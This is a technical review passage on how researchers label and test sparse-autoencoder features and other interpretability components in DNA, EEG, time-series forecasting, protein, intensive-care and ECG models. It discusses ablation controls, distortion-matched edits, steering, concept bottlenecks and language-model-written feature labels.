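A database match can be too coarse as a label. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* describes patterns that all match the binding motif of the same protein, ARID3A, even though some raise a model's prediction and others lower it. Motif counts also discard position, as *SeqMaestro* (2026) points out. In its example, counts of three motifs predicted how cells process certain gene segments with an AUROC of 0.722. SeqMaestro's own model reached 0.875, but it used ten features, which may explain part of the difference. Some database entries also come from neural networks.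 *JASPAR 2026* adds motifs extracted from 1,259 models of 240 DNA-binding proteins, so a match with one of these may only show that two networks learned the same pattern from similar data.

The scores may also highlight the wrong letters. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for systematic tests of interpretability methods in genomics, compares the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence with the annotated binding site. For the protein CTCF, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method tested. For GATA1 and MAX, the median was 0.2 to 0.4, and many sequences had almost no overlap.

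For models that predict DNA letters, an element's high score may not indicate a biological function. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) explains that deleting any element that helps predict its surroundings makes those surroundings less likely under the model, whether or not the element regulates a gene.

Similar problems affect sparse autoencoder features. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* reports hundreds of significant motifs that link features of Borzoi, a model of gene regulation, to known binding sites. But *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (Ali, 2026) found that simple motif matching produced hundreds of spurious labels in two other DNA models. A feature that responds to repeats or to DNA rich in G and C can match a binding motif with the same composition. Ali removed these matches by comparing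 sequences of similar composition that differed in whether the motif's protein binds them.

### Deleting binding sites from AlphaGenome's input

Researchers can also start with candidate sites and delete them one at a time. Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, did this with a foundation model that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements. They looked near the gene TSC22D3 for places where the protein C/EBPβ might bind, and found 11 candidates of 12 letters each. They deleted each candidate and compared the predicted level of H3K27ac, a chemical mark found on active regulatory DNA, in a window $U$ of 1,152 letters:

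$$\mathrm{LFC} = \log_2 \frac{\epsilon + \sum_{x \in U} H_{\text{deleted}}(x)}{\epsilon + \sum_{x \in U} H_{\text{original}}(x)}$$

Here $H$ is the predicted signal, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any deletion may change the prediction somewhat, so Liang and colleagues also made 3,000 deletions of the same length at random positions. They labelled a site functional if its effect fell outside the middle 95% of these control effects. Deleting two of the sites lowered the predicted mark by 18% and 17%, so they labelled these activating. Deleting a third site raised it by 16%, so they labelled that site repressive. The other eight were neutral.

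By chance, about 0.55 of the 11 sites would pass this threshold on average. Three did, but none of them passes a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The smallest p-value is 0.014, and it would have had to be 0.0045 or less to pass on its own.

Liang and colleagues compared the labels with the results of an experiment that removed C/EBPβ from a related line of cancer cells. In untreated cells, five of the sites were measurable. Two agreed with the model, two were neutral in one test and activating in the other, and the one the model labelled repressive was activating. After treatment with dexamethasone, a drug that switches on TSC22D3, all 11 sites appeared activating, and only two matched their labels.

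Liang and colleagues argue that the comparison is indirect, because the experiment removes the protein everywhere while the model test removes one site at a time. This difference could reasonably explain the mismatches, but it also means that the matches give only limited support to the label of any single site.

### When one edit changes the signal more than the other

Every 12-letter deletion removes the same amount of DNA, but filters are harder to compare because removing a strong frequency band changes a signal much more than removing a weak one. Cao and colleagues measured how much this matters for brain signals.

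They trained sparse autoencoders with 32 active features per token on two brain-signal models, CBraMod and REVE, and on DINOv3, an image model that received each recording as a picture. With three datasets and three depths in each model, this gave 27 configurations. In each one they removed either the alpha band, at 8–12 Hz, or a control band of equal width at 30–34 Hz. If $f_j$ is the share of tokens on which feature $j$ is active, their response ratio is

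$$R = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_j\,\lvert f_j^{\text{alpha removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\rvert}{\mathrm{mean}_j\,\lvert f_j^{\text{control removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\rvert}$$

The average ratio was 7.33, and it was above 1 in all 27 configurations. But brain signals are weaker at higher frequencies, so removing the alpha band also changed the signal itself 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the control band, depending on the dataset. This makes the ratios weaker evidence for alpha features than they seem on their own.

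Cao and colleagues therefore made the two edits equally large. They measured the distortion between a recording $x$ and its filtered version $x'$ as

$$D = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. For each recording, they took the smaller of the two distortions, $D^\star$, and blended each filtered signal $x_b$ with the original:

$$x_b(\lambda_b) = (1-\lambda_b)\,x + \lambda_b\,x_b, \qquad \lambda_b = \sqrt{D^\star / D_b}$$

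Blending multiplies the difference from the original by $\lambda_b$, so it multiplies the squared distortion by $\lambda_b^2$. If removing the alpha band gives a squared distortion of 0.16 and removing the control band gives 0.0025, the alpha edit gets a weight of 0.125 and the control edit stays at full strength. Both then have a squared distortion of 0.0025.

Most of the original contrast disappeared once the edits were matched in size. The average ratio fell to 1.42, with a median of 1.24, and 19 of the 27 configurations remained above 1. The remaining contrast varied between models. REVE averaged 1.81, with all nine configurations above 1, and CBraMod averaged 1.41, with seven of nine above 1. DINOv3 averaged 1.02.

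Even the remaining preference depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the responses to the full-strength filters by the spectral energy removed, the average ratio was 0.28, and all 27 configurations fell below 1. The matched edit also typically weakened the alpha rhythm by only about 12% to 36% instead of removing it, since the median alpha weight was 0.12, 0.15 or 0.36 depending on the dataset. A feature that switches off only when the rhythm is nearly gone would hardly respond to such an edit.

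The three test sets had only 2, 4 and 15 subjects. Resampling these subjects gave a range of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average ratio, but two subjects can be resampled in only three ways, so this range is weak evidence about other people. The 27 configurations reuse the same recordings, and most rely on a single trained dictionary.

### From sensitivity to meaning

Cao and colleagues separate several claims that researchers often run together. The table applies them to the alpha band.

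| Claim | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: activations change when the band is removed | The edit alone | Found in all 27 configurations |
| Relative sensitivity: they change more than for a control edit | A control with equal distortion | Average ratio of 1.42; above 1 in 19 of 27 |
| Specificity: they change more than for other edits in general | Many different edits with equal distortion | Not tested |
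| Meaning: a particular feature represents alpha | Specificity for that feature, and activity that follows alpha in unedited recordings | Weak correlations of mixed sign |

The ratio averages over a whole dictionary, so it can't show that any particular feature responds to alpha. The autoencoders also keep a fixed number of features active, so when one feature becomes inactive, another takes its place. Some of the measured change may therefore come from features unrelated to alpha.

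The weak, mostly negative correlations with alpha power are also inconclusive. Cao and colleagues chose the features for that comparison based on their response to full-strength filters, so the features may not pass the matched test. The correlations also used alpha power averaged over the whole recording and would miss a feature for short bursts of alpha or for alpha in one region of the head.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

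Even a feature with a well-tested response label may affect the output in an unexpected way. Suppose a feature in an electricity forecaster is active during steep morning rises. The forecaster may have learned that such rises end by mid-morning, and use the feature to flatten the forecast. The feature would then need a second label, such as "makes the forecast level off", because "steep morning rise" describes only what it responds to. Someone who knew only the first label might increase the feature's activation to produce a steeper forecast and get a flatter one.

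The two labels need different tests.

| | Response label | Effect label |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Steep morning rise" | "Makes the forecast level off" |
| Test | Edit the rise and measure the activation | Change the feature and measure the forecast |
| Baseline | The unedited recording | The forecast with the feature unchanged, including any reconstruction error |
| Control | Other edits that distort the signal equally | Other features or random directions, changed by an equal amount |
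| Check on new data | Predict when the feature will be active | Predict how the forecast will move |

The baseline for measuring a feature's effect is easy to get wrong, as in Mishra's ablations of Chronos. One way to avoid reconstruction error is to subtract the feature directly from the model's original activity, replacing $h$ with $h - z_i w_i$. Liu and Xie include this control in TSEVAL.

Their case study also shows that a feature can match a measured property and still matter little for the forecast. Removing shared features that followed a shape measure changed the forecast at least twice as much as removing comparison features. For features private to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on the ETTh1 dataset but only 1.30 on ETTm1 and 1.06 on ETTh2, so on ETTh2 removing the features that followed a shape measure had almost the same effect as removing comparison features.

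Liu and Xie matched the comparison features on how often they were active, but don't describe matching them on how strongly they were active. Removing a feature with larger activations subtracts a longer vector, so larger edits may account for part of the higher ratios, as in the unmatched brain-signal comparison.

Ali used ablation to test features labelled with binding sites in two DNA models. Removing a feature shifted the model's predictions in the expected way for 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested in each condition. Randomly selected features and scrambled binding labels gave no detectable signal. The scrambled labels are an important control because they test whether the effect is tied to the label, while random features only test whether the effect is unusually large.

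### Steering a forecast

Researchers can also raise a feature or another direction to see what it adds to the output, which is called steering. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* describes a version for MOMENT and Chronos that needs no sparse autoencoder. Its authors, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, ran constant and sinusoidal series through each model and took the median activity of each group at every layer $i$. The difference between the medians is the steering vector, which they added while the model processed a new series:

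$$S_i = M_i^{\text{sine}} - M_i^{\text{constant}}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i$$

The steered models produced a periodic output from a constant series. A vector built from rising series produced a trend, and a mixture of the two vectors produced both. In a dataset of heartbeats, steering turned series classified as normal into series classified as abnormal. Steering worked with $\lambda = 1$ in MOMENT, while Chronos needed about 0.1. Steering a single token was not enough, so Wiliński and colleagues had to steer all of them.

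That last detail makes the result less surprising. If a constant series has activity close to the median for its group, adding the full difference at every token gives

$$M_i^{\text{constant}} + \big(M_i^{\text{sine}} - M_i^{\text{constant}}\big) = M_i^{\text{sine}}$$

The model then receives something close to the typical activity for a sine wave, so one would expect a wavy output. This result shows that the activity carries the pattern to the output, but not that the model has one reusable feature for periodicity. The researcher also needs the label in advance to choose the two groups, so the method can confirm the effect of a known concept but can't label an unknown feature.

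### Two different papers called TimeSAE

Steering the features of a sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order. The researcher starts with an unlabelled feature, changes it and watches how the output responds. The *TimeSAE* paper on MOMENT found linear shifts in forecasts and interprets them as confirmation that the model represents concepts as directions.

The linear response is weaker evidence than it sounds. For a small change along any direction $w$, a smooth model $f$ responds approximately linearly:

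$$f(h + \lambda w) \approx f(h) + \lambda\, J w$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to $h$. A random direction would usually give a linear shift too. To support a label such as "raises the trend", a feature would have to change the trend more than random directions of the same length do, leave properties such as the daily cycle mostly unchanged, and do both on many different series.

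The other *TimeSAE*, by Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, applies its autoencoder to the input series rather than to the model's internal activity. The autoencoder splits the series into features, rebuilds the series from them, and sends the result to the forecaster or classifier. Researchers can therefore use it on models such as TimeGPT, which they can reach only through an online service. But its features are patterns in the signal that affect the output, and they may not correspond to anything inside the model.

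To name these features, a person supplies examples of a concept, and a classifier learns to separate the activations they produce from those of random examples. To test whether the relevant features matter, Oublal and colleagues remove them, rebuild the series as $\tilde x^-$ and measure how far the output moves:

$$\mathcal{F}_x = \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x^-) \rVert_2^2$$

A higher score counts as better. TimeSAE scored highest in three of five comparisons with other explanation methods. On one electricity-transformer dataset, for example, it scored 2.12 and the next best method scored 1.90. A method called CounTS scored slightly higher than TimeSAE in the other two comparisons, on heart traces and the movements of long jumpers.

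The score rises when a method removes more of the signal, whether or not the removed part was meaningful. It also includes reconstruction error, because it is measured from $f(x)$ instead of from the output for the full reconstruction. Reconstruction error is probably not the main reason for TimeSAE's high scores. Oublal and colleagues train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output, and if reconstruction error were the main reason, dropping that requirement should have raised the score. When they dropped it on a synthetic dataset, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31.

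### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

For language models, Liu and Deng estimate what a feature does without running any examples. They treat a feature as two directions. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $w_i$ is what it adds to the model's activity. They compare $e_i$ with the vectors for input tokens and $w_i$ with those the model uses to choose output tokens:

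$$\ell_i^{\text{in}} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \ell_i^{\text{out}} = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(w_i)$$

Each result has one score per token in the vocabulary. For one feature in Gemma 2, the highest-scoring output tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so the label for its effect is obvious.

In two sizes of Gemma 2, only 24% and 26% of features had a coherent group of output tokens, although these shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng calibrated by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, while more than half of those in the last layer matched output tokens. Checking only inputs or only outputs would therefore miss most features in some layers. Some features may match neither because they influence which earlier tokens the model attends to.

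Liu and Deng tested the output labels by setting features to zero. They paired each labelled feature with a feature that had no coherent tokens, was active at the same position and made a change of equal size. Across 16 sets of tests, the labelled feature had the larger effect on the predicted score of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in that score was 0.8 to 7.1 for the labelled features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

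The method should transfer most easily to Chronos, whose tokens are 4,096 levels of a series. The output scores for a decoder feature would show which levels it makes more likely, so a feature that favours high levels over low ones could be labelled "raises the forecast". A forecaster that works with patches has no vocabulary, but its last step is often a matrix that turns internal vectors into future values. In PatchTST this matrix has a separate block $W_p$ for each patch position $p$, so a feature in the last layer changes the normalised forecast by roughly

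$$\Delta \hat y = z_i\, W_p\, w_i$$

A feature's direct effect on the forecast is a curve with one value for each future time step. It could show, for example, that a feature raises the forecast for the next six hours and lowers it for the following night. For features in earlier layers, the curve is a first guess because it leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature. A researcher can check it by subtracting the feature from the model's activity on new recordings and comparing the actual change in the forecast with the curve.

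## Building the label into the dictionary during training

The methods described so far look for labels after the dictionary has finished training. Researchers can also constrain the training so that they know part of each label in advance. TSAE's private dictionaries do this in a small way, because each of their features belongs to one variable. Stronger constraints fix the whole concept that a feature should represent. This saves labelling work, but a constrained feature may match its label even if the original model has no such feature.

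### A forecaster with assigned concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema adapted this idea to Autoformer, a forecasting transformer, in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (2024). Their extended version, *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series* (2026), adds a synthetic test.

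Van Sprang and colleagues use an Autoformer with three encoder layers and no sparse autoencoder. They divide the second layer into three components, which are either attention heads or slices of the feed-forward block's output. They train the first component to resemble a linear model that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, and the second to resemble the hour of the day. The third is left unconstrained so that it can carry any other information useful for the forecast. They also remove the connection that normally lets information skip this part of the layer.

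The measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment. Let $X$ hold a component's activity, with one row per time step, and let $Y$ hold the concept's values for the same steps. After centring each column on zero,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two differ only by scaling and rotation. If each has a single column, it equals the squared correlation. The training loss combines forecast error with the average score over the $c$ assigned concepts:

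$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \mathrm{CKA}_i\Big)$$

In the synthetic test, the series was a sum of three waves, and van Sprang and colleagues assigned one attention head to each. The heads scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.37. Random noise made up 56% of the third wave's variance, so even a head that followed the clean wave perfectly would have scored only about 0.44.

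On hourly electricity use, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the feed-forward components scored 0.80 for the linear model and 0.99 for the hour. In an Autoformer without the bottleneck, no component scored above 0.39 for either concept. The table shows the effect on squared forecast error.

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Linear model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.497 |
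| Traffic | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.405 | 3.586 | 3.661 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.082 |
| Power transformers | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.034 |

The feed-forward bottleneck raised the error by 1% to 12% on four datasets and lowered it on the other two. The attention bottleneck raised the error on five, by as much as 28% on exchange rates. However, the linear model alone had a lower error than the unconstrained transformer on five of the six datasets, so they are an easy test of whether a forecaster can work with a few simple concepts.

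To test the hour-of-day label, van Sprang and colleagues shifted the timestamps in the electricity data by up to 23 hours, which made the forecasts worse. They then replaced the activity of the hour-of-day component with its activity under the correct timestamps. In the feed-forward version, this restored almost all the original accuracy at every shift, so the wrong timestamps must have reduced accuracy almost entirely through that component.

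The component may still carry other information. Van Sprang and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks can leak, meaning that later layers use information in a component beyond its assigned concept. The free component also scored 0.45 for hour of day, so that label isn't exclusive to one component. Someone still has to label the free component. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest, based on plots of its contribution to the forecast, that it picks up high-frequency patterns.

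These labels describe a forecaster trained to have them. They can't tell us what an existing forecaster learned without the constraint.

### Features reserved for known protein functions

In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 without changing the model. They used 77,647 proteins that curators had annotated with Gene Ontology terms. They reserved some features in each dictionary for these terms and left the rest without fixed labels.

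For each term $i$, a classifier estimates from the model's activity $x$ whether the term applies:

$$\pi_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets. The annotations determine the direction $w_i$, and the reserved feature's encoder uses the same direction multiplied by a positive number $e^{r_i}$. Reconstruction training can change $r_i$ but not $w_i$, so it affects how strongly the feature responds but not its direction.

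If the classifier gives a term a probability above 0.5, the activation of the feature reserved for that term must be at least the average activation of the free features. Training also uses relations between terms, for example by representing each term as a ball and adding a penalty when a narrower term's ball extends outside the broader term's ball.

Liu and colleagues compared how well ProtSAE and an ordinary TopK autoencoder predict protein functions. After training the ordinary autoencoder, they trained classifiers on its features, so both methods used annotations. They also trained a linear probe directly on ESM-2's activity.

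| Method | Best F1 over all thresholds | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder, interpreted afterwards | 0.444 | 0.379 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 | 0.537 | 0.522 |

ProtSAE clearly improves on labelling features after training, but the linear probe does about as well. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from learning the directions from annotations, which a probe also does. ProtSAE's advantage is that its directions are part of a dictionary that reconstructs the model's activity about as well as an ordinary dictionary does.

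Some of the dictionary's results suggest that ESM-2 has no natural feature for many of these terms. When Liu and colleagues allowed reconstruction training to change $w_i$, reconstruction improved slightly, but the features became much worse at predicting their terms. Without the minimum activation, the dictionary also relied more on its free features. ESM-2's activity contains information about protein function, but the directions that best predict a function apparently differ from those that best reconstruct the activity.

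An imposed label can also be too coarse. Gene Ontology terms apply to whole proteins, so they don't specify which amino acids should activate a feature. For example, the feature for "iron ion binding" is strongly active in one TonB-dependent receptor, a protein that transports iron. The feature may respond to this family of receptors instead of to iron binding. Liu and colleagues also trained a dictionary on data that mark individual metal-binding amino acids, which makes this error less likely.

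One experiment tested whether reserved features affect the model's output by hiding half of the amino acids in proteins related to seven terms and having ESM-2 fill them in, with and without steering. With steering, the predicted structures were closer to those of natural proteins annotated with the term. This supports the labels, but steering with a different reserved feature by the same amount would show whether the effect depends on the term.

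### Three variables and a time window

In *ProtSAE*, researchers choose the concepts. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the form of the label. Its autoencoder, TI-SAE, gives each feature a short list of variables and shows when the feature is active in each patient.

They applied it to models that read the first 48 hours of intensive-care records and predict whether a patient will die in hospital, be readmitted within 30 days or stay for more than seven days. The records come from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, and include 135 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs.

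For each hour $t$ and measured variable $v$, the frozen model provides a vector $h_{t,v}$. The activation of feature $k$ is

$$a_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v} W_{kv}\,(h_{t,v} \cdot d_k) + b_k\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, $d_k$ is the feature's direction and $W_{kv}$ is the weight of variable $v$. The encoder can use five variables per feature, and the decoder can write to only three of them. Those three variables are the same for every patient, so anyone can read them from the feature's parameters.

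The timing works differently. Each feature has up to four bell-shaped windows,

$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and activity outside the selected windows is suppressed. TI-SAE computes the centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ from the feature's activations in each patient. A window can show that a kidney feature was active around hour 20 in one patient, but the feature has no fixed hour that could form part of its general label.

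A training penalty also encourages each feature to take its variables from one of ten groups, most of them organ systems. One feature, for example, combines blood urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output, all related to the kidneys. With the penalty, 91.9% of features have at least two variables from the same group, compared with 36.9% without it.

The variable lists make labels easier to check. When Yeo and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the ten leading features for one patient were active in every patient. A language model labelled these features from their top examples, and the labels contradicted each other, including both "stable vital signs" and low blood pressure requiring drugs. The labels probably described the patients in the examples more than the features.

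But a listed variable may contribute little. A feature for stable blood pressure also lists NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure, although nobody had measured it in any of the four example stays. Another feature lists temperature, an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but the last two are so rarely recorded that the feature effectively detects temperature alone. Anyone using the list should check it against the measurements available when the feature is active.

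### Which observations drive the prediction

After training the dictionary, Yeo and colleagues trained a separate selector to choose the windows that matter for each patient's prediction. They tested this method on five models, using 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. In each test, they altered between 5% and 50% of a patient's observations, starting with those ranked most important, and averaged the change in the prediction. A larger change means the ranking is more faithful to the model.

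Their main test replaced each observation with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable. They also tried deleting observations and replacing them with the variable's median. Each cell below gives TI-SAE's score followed by the best score among the other methods, averaged over the three tasks and both databases.

| Model | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
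| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

TI-SAE leads on four models in the main test, but on only two when observations are deleted and one when they are replaced with the median. Yeo and colleagues reasonably prefer the replacement used in the main test because it gives the most realistic records, but the lead depends on that choice. STraTS repeatedly averages its internal vectors, which blurs the differences between variables that TI-SAE relies on.

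Much of the performance comes from the selector, which learns to reproduce the model's prediction from the chosen windows. Windows chosen by activation alone scored only 0.006 to 0.037 in the main test. The dictionary also helps. For deaths in MIMIC-III, the full method scored 0.149 on the discrete transformer, while a selector trained directly on the model's activity scored 0.038.

### What the clinicians rated

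Each feature had a list of three variables but still needed a clinical label, which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote. For each feature, the model received the variables and their weights, how often the feature was active, the odds ratio for death, and up to 20 example stays with measurements.

Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of these labels from 1 to 5, where 4 meant mostly accurate with minor issues. Their average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. No label received a 1, but six received a 2 from at least one clinician. A common problem was a diagnosis more specific than the evidence supported, such as cardiogenic shock when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Agreement between pairs of clinicians was limited, with weighted kappas of 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

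The clinicians saw the variables, the odds ratio and up to ten example stays, largely the same evidence Claude had used to name the features. Yeo and colleagues report no control labels, such as labels taken from other features. The ratings therefore show that the names summarise the evidence reasonably well, but not that they predict when a feature will be active. Almost any sensible label for urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output would mention the kidneys. The odds ratio may also have influenced the names, although it describes patient outcomes rather than what the feature detects.

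A describe-and-predict test on new stays would be stronger, with labels from other features in the same organ group as a demanding control.

The same clinicians also compared two explanations, both written by Claude, for each of 50 predictions. One was based on TI-SAE's labelled features and the other on individual measurements highlighted by Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method. By majority vote, the clinicians found that TI-SAE's explanation identified clinical concepts better in 39 cases and worse in four, with seven ties. But when another language model, GPT-4o, judged versions without the labels, it preferred TI-SAE's by only 24 to 23. When Claude first grouped the highlighted measurements into concepts for each patient, GPT-4o preferred the Integrated Gradients version by 39 to 11. The clinicians' preference was therefore probably due more to the wording of the labels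 than to the underlying features.

### Does an imposed label describe the model?

TI-SAE would assign three variables to every feature even if the underlying network had random weights, and the penalty would still favour variables from the same organ system. Short lists of related variables are therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Removing the penalty raised the faithfulness score from 0.149 to 0.184, so the penalty makes features easier to label but worse at identifying what drives the prediction.

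Comparing dictionaries from different models also suggests that the variable lists reflect the data and the constraints more than any particular model. Yeo and colleagues paired features from the discrete transformer with features from each of the other four models. In 78% to 88% of pairs, the features shared at least two of their three variables, compared with 0.7% by chance. But the strength of their activity across patients correlated at only 0.11 to 0.25. Retraining the dictionary on the same model gave a correlation of 0.36, so retraining accounts for part of the disagreement.

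*ProtSAE* and TI-SAE leave the original model frozen, so the constraint can't have changed it, but a dictionary can still contain directions that the model doesn't use. Good reconstruction partly answers this objection. TI-SAE's reconstructions have cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.91 with the original activity, which leaves at least 17% to 31% of the activity's squared length unexplained. In *ProtSAE*, good reconstruction is weaker evidence about the reserved features because the free ones can account for most of it.

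Interventions are more convincing. Yeo and colleagues removed TI-SAE features from the set chosen by the selector and measured the change in the predicted probability of death. Removing the 26 features ranked most important changed it by 0.170, while removing 26 in random order changed it by 0.099. These features affect the prediction, but the experiment doesn't test whether their names are accurate.

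The timestamp experiment comes closer to testing a label, because van Sprang and colleagues changed one known property of the input and repaired only the component assigned to it. A researcher could do the same with TI-SAE by raising the creatinine values in a patient's record and restoring only the kidney feature to its original activation. If the prediction returned most of the way to its original value, and restoring other features of similar strength had little effect, the label would describe something the model uses.

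## Language models that describe features from prepared evidence

In TI-SAE, a language model labelled clinical features from lists of variables, and Simon and Zou used one to label protein features from database records. Neither model had to read a raw signal. Whether automatic labelling can also work on signals that nobody has already described in words depends on how well a language model can read a series directly, and on how far a program can turn a feature's behaviour into evidence that a language model can read.

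### How well language models read a series

The simplest approach would be to give a language model the top-activating windows as numbers or plots. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a published set of reasoning questions about time series. Its average score was 0.563 given the values as text, 0.610 given a plot, and 0.599 given both. The older GPT-4o did slightly better with text (0.540) than with plots (0.517). Plots help open models more consistently, and *Thoth* (2026) reports that models given plots beat text-only models of the same size.

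Medical signals are harder. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) used an agent to generate exam questions about five datasets, three medical and the others on finance and weather. None of the six vision-language models tested averaged above 0.55. GPT-5 scored 0.515, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.510 and GPT-4o 0.440. GPT-5 did worse on the medical data than on the weather data. The models could usually recognise simple patterns but failed on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

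Labelling a feature takes several steps too. The model has to recognise a shape in each example, find what the examples share, and rule out anything that inactive examples also share. These scores are for models from 2025, so they probably understate what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026. They still suggest that a summariser given only raw windows would often be wrong, which is a good reason to do part of the analysis beforehand.

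### Locating a feature in the heartbeat

In *CADENCE*, from July 2026, Duan and colleagues used a program to do that part of the work. They studied CSFM, a six-layer heart-signal model that its developers pretrained on data from about 1.7 million people. Each token covers a tenth of a second of one lead. Duan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the last layer, using nine million tokens from 150,000 hospital recordings. On average, 128 features are active per token, and the dictionary recovers 96.8% of the variation in the layer's activity. Of the 8,192 features, 1,710 are dead. Larger dictionaries mostly added dead features, which made up 70% of a dictionary of 32,768.

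The program takes the eight test recordings in which a feature is most active and first identifies which leads are involved. If one lead carries more than half of the activation, the program names the feature after that lead. Otherwise, it checks whether an anatomical group of leads carries more than half. It labels the feature "global" if at least nine of the 12 leads each have more than 40% of the strongest lead's activation.

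The program then finds the feature's place in the heartbeat. A normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave. The main spike, called the QRS complex, comes next, followed by the nearly flat ST segment and a broader bump, the T wave. A standard tool detects the R peak, the tip of the main spike, in every beat. The program averages the feature's activation around these peaks and applies fixed rules, where one patch is a tenth of a second:

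| Where the feature is active | Beat phase in its name |
|---|---|
| Mostly outside the window from two patches before the R peak to six after it | Rhythm, not tied to the beat |
| In a stretch at least three patches wide | Broad QRS |
| Strongest two or more patches before the R peak | P wave |
| Strongest one patch before | Start of the QRS |
| Strongest in the same patch | QRS |
| Strongest one patch after | End of the QRS |
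| Strongest two patches after | ST segment |
| Strongest later than that | T wave |

A feature that is active mostly in lead aVR and peaks one patch after the R peak gets a name like "aVR, end of QRS", which doesn't depend on any diagnosis.

Fixed offsets from the R peak work better at slow heart rates than at fast ones. At 120 beats a minute, R peaks are five patches apart, so activity five patches after one peak may belong to the next beat. In a healthy heart, a whole QRS complex lasts only about one patch, so "start" and "end" are approximate.

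### What the language model received

Duan and colleagues did not request a description for every feature. They excluded dead features, features with fewer than 20 strongly activating recordings, features active in more than 90% of recordings, and features whose highest activation was very low. They also excluded features spread over too many leads, measured by the entropy of the shares $p_l$ of activation in each lead. On a scale where equal activation in all 12 leads gives 1, this is

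$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 12}\sum_{l=1}^{12} p_l \log p_l$$

and the limit was 0.85. On that scale, a feature spread evenly over eight leads scores 0.84 and passes, while one spread over nine scores 0.88 and fails.

After this filter, 2,991 features remained, or 46% of the live ones. For each feature they described, Duan and colleagues sent GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, two images and a short text:

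- The first image shows eight short pieces of signal where the feature is most active, with the active patch in red.
- The second shows all 12 leads around the single strongest activation, again with the patch in red.
- The text counts how often the feature's top tokens fall in each lead and each beat phase, and names the most common lead and its group.

The language model is instructed to report the lead, the beat phase, the shape of the wave and whether the examples agree. It should name the feature by its geometry, and use a diagnosis only if the waveform clearly supports one. The answer has fixed fields, including a name of at most six words, a description of the shape and a confidence level.

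The paper is inconsistent about whether the model also received diagnostic text. It states that the model received no text from the machine's reports, but the printed prompt has places for common report phrases and for the best-matching diagnosis with its AUROC, both marked as auxiliary. Adding the full report text of the top recordings raised the median description score only from 0.665 to 0.670, so such text probably has little effect on the scores. But if the model did receive the best-matching diagnosis, a description that fits this diagnosis does not independently confirm the match.

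The language model can add a description of the waveform's shape, as it did for feature 1173. The program's counts had already placed this feature in lead aVR at the end of the QRS complex. From the images, GPT-5.4 mini described a small upward rebound or notch just after a mostly negative QRS, and it named the feature "aVR terminal upstroke."

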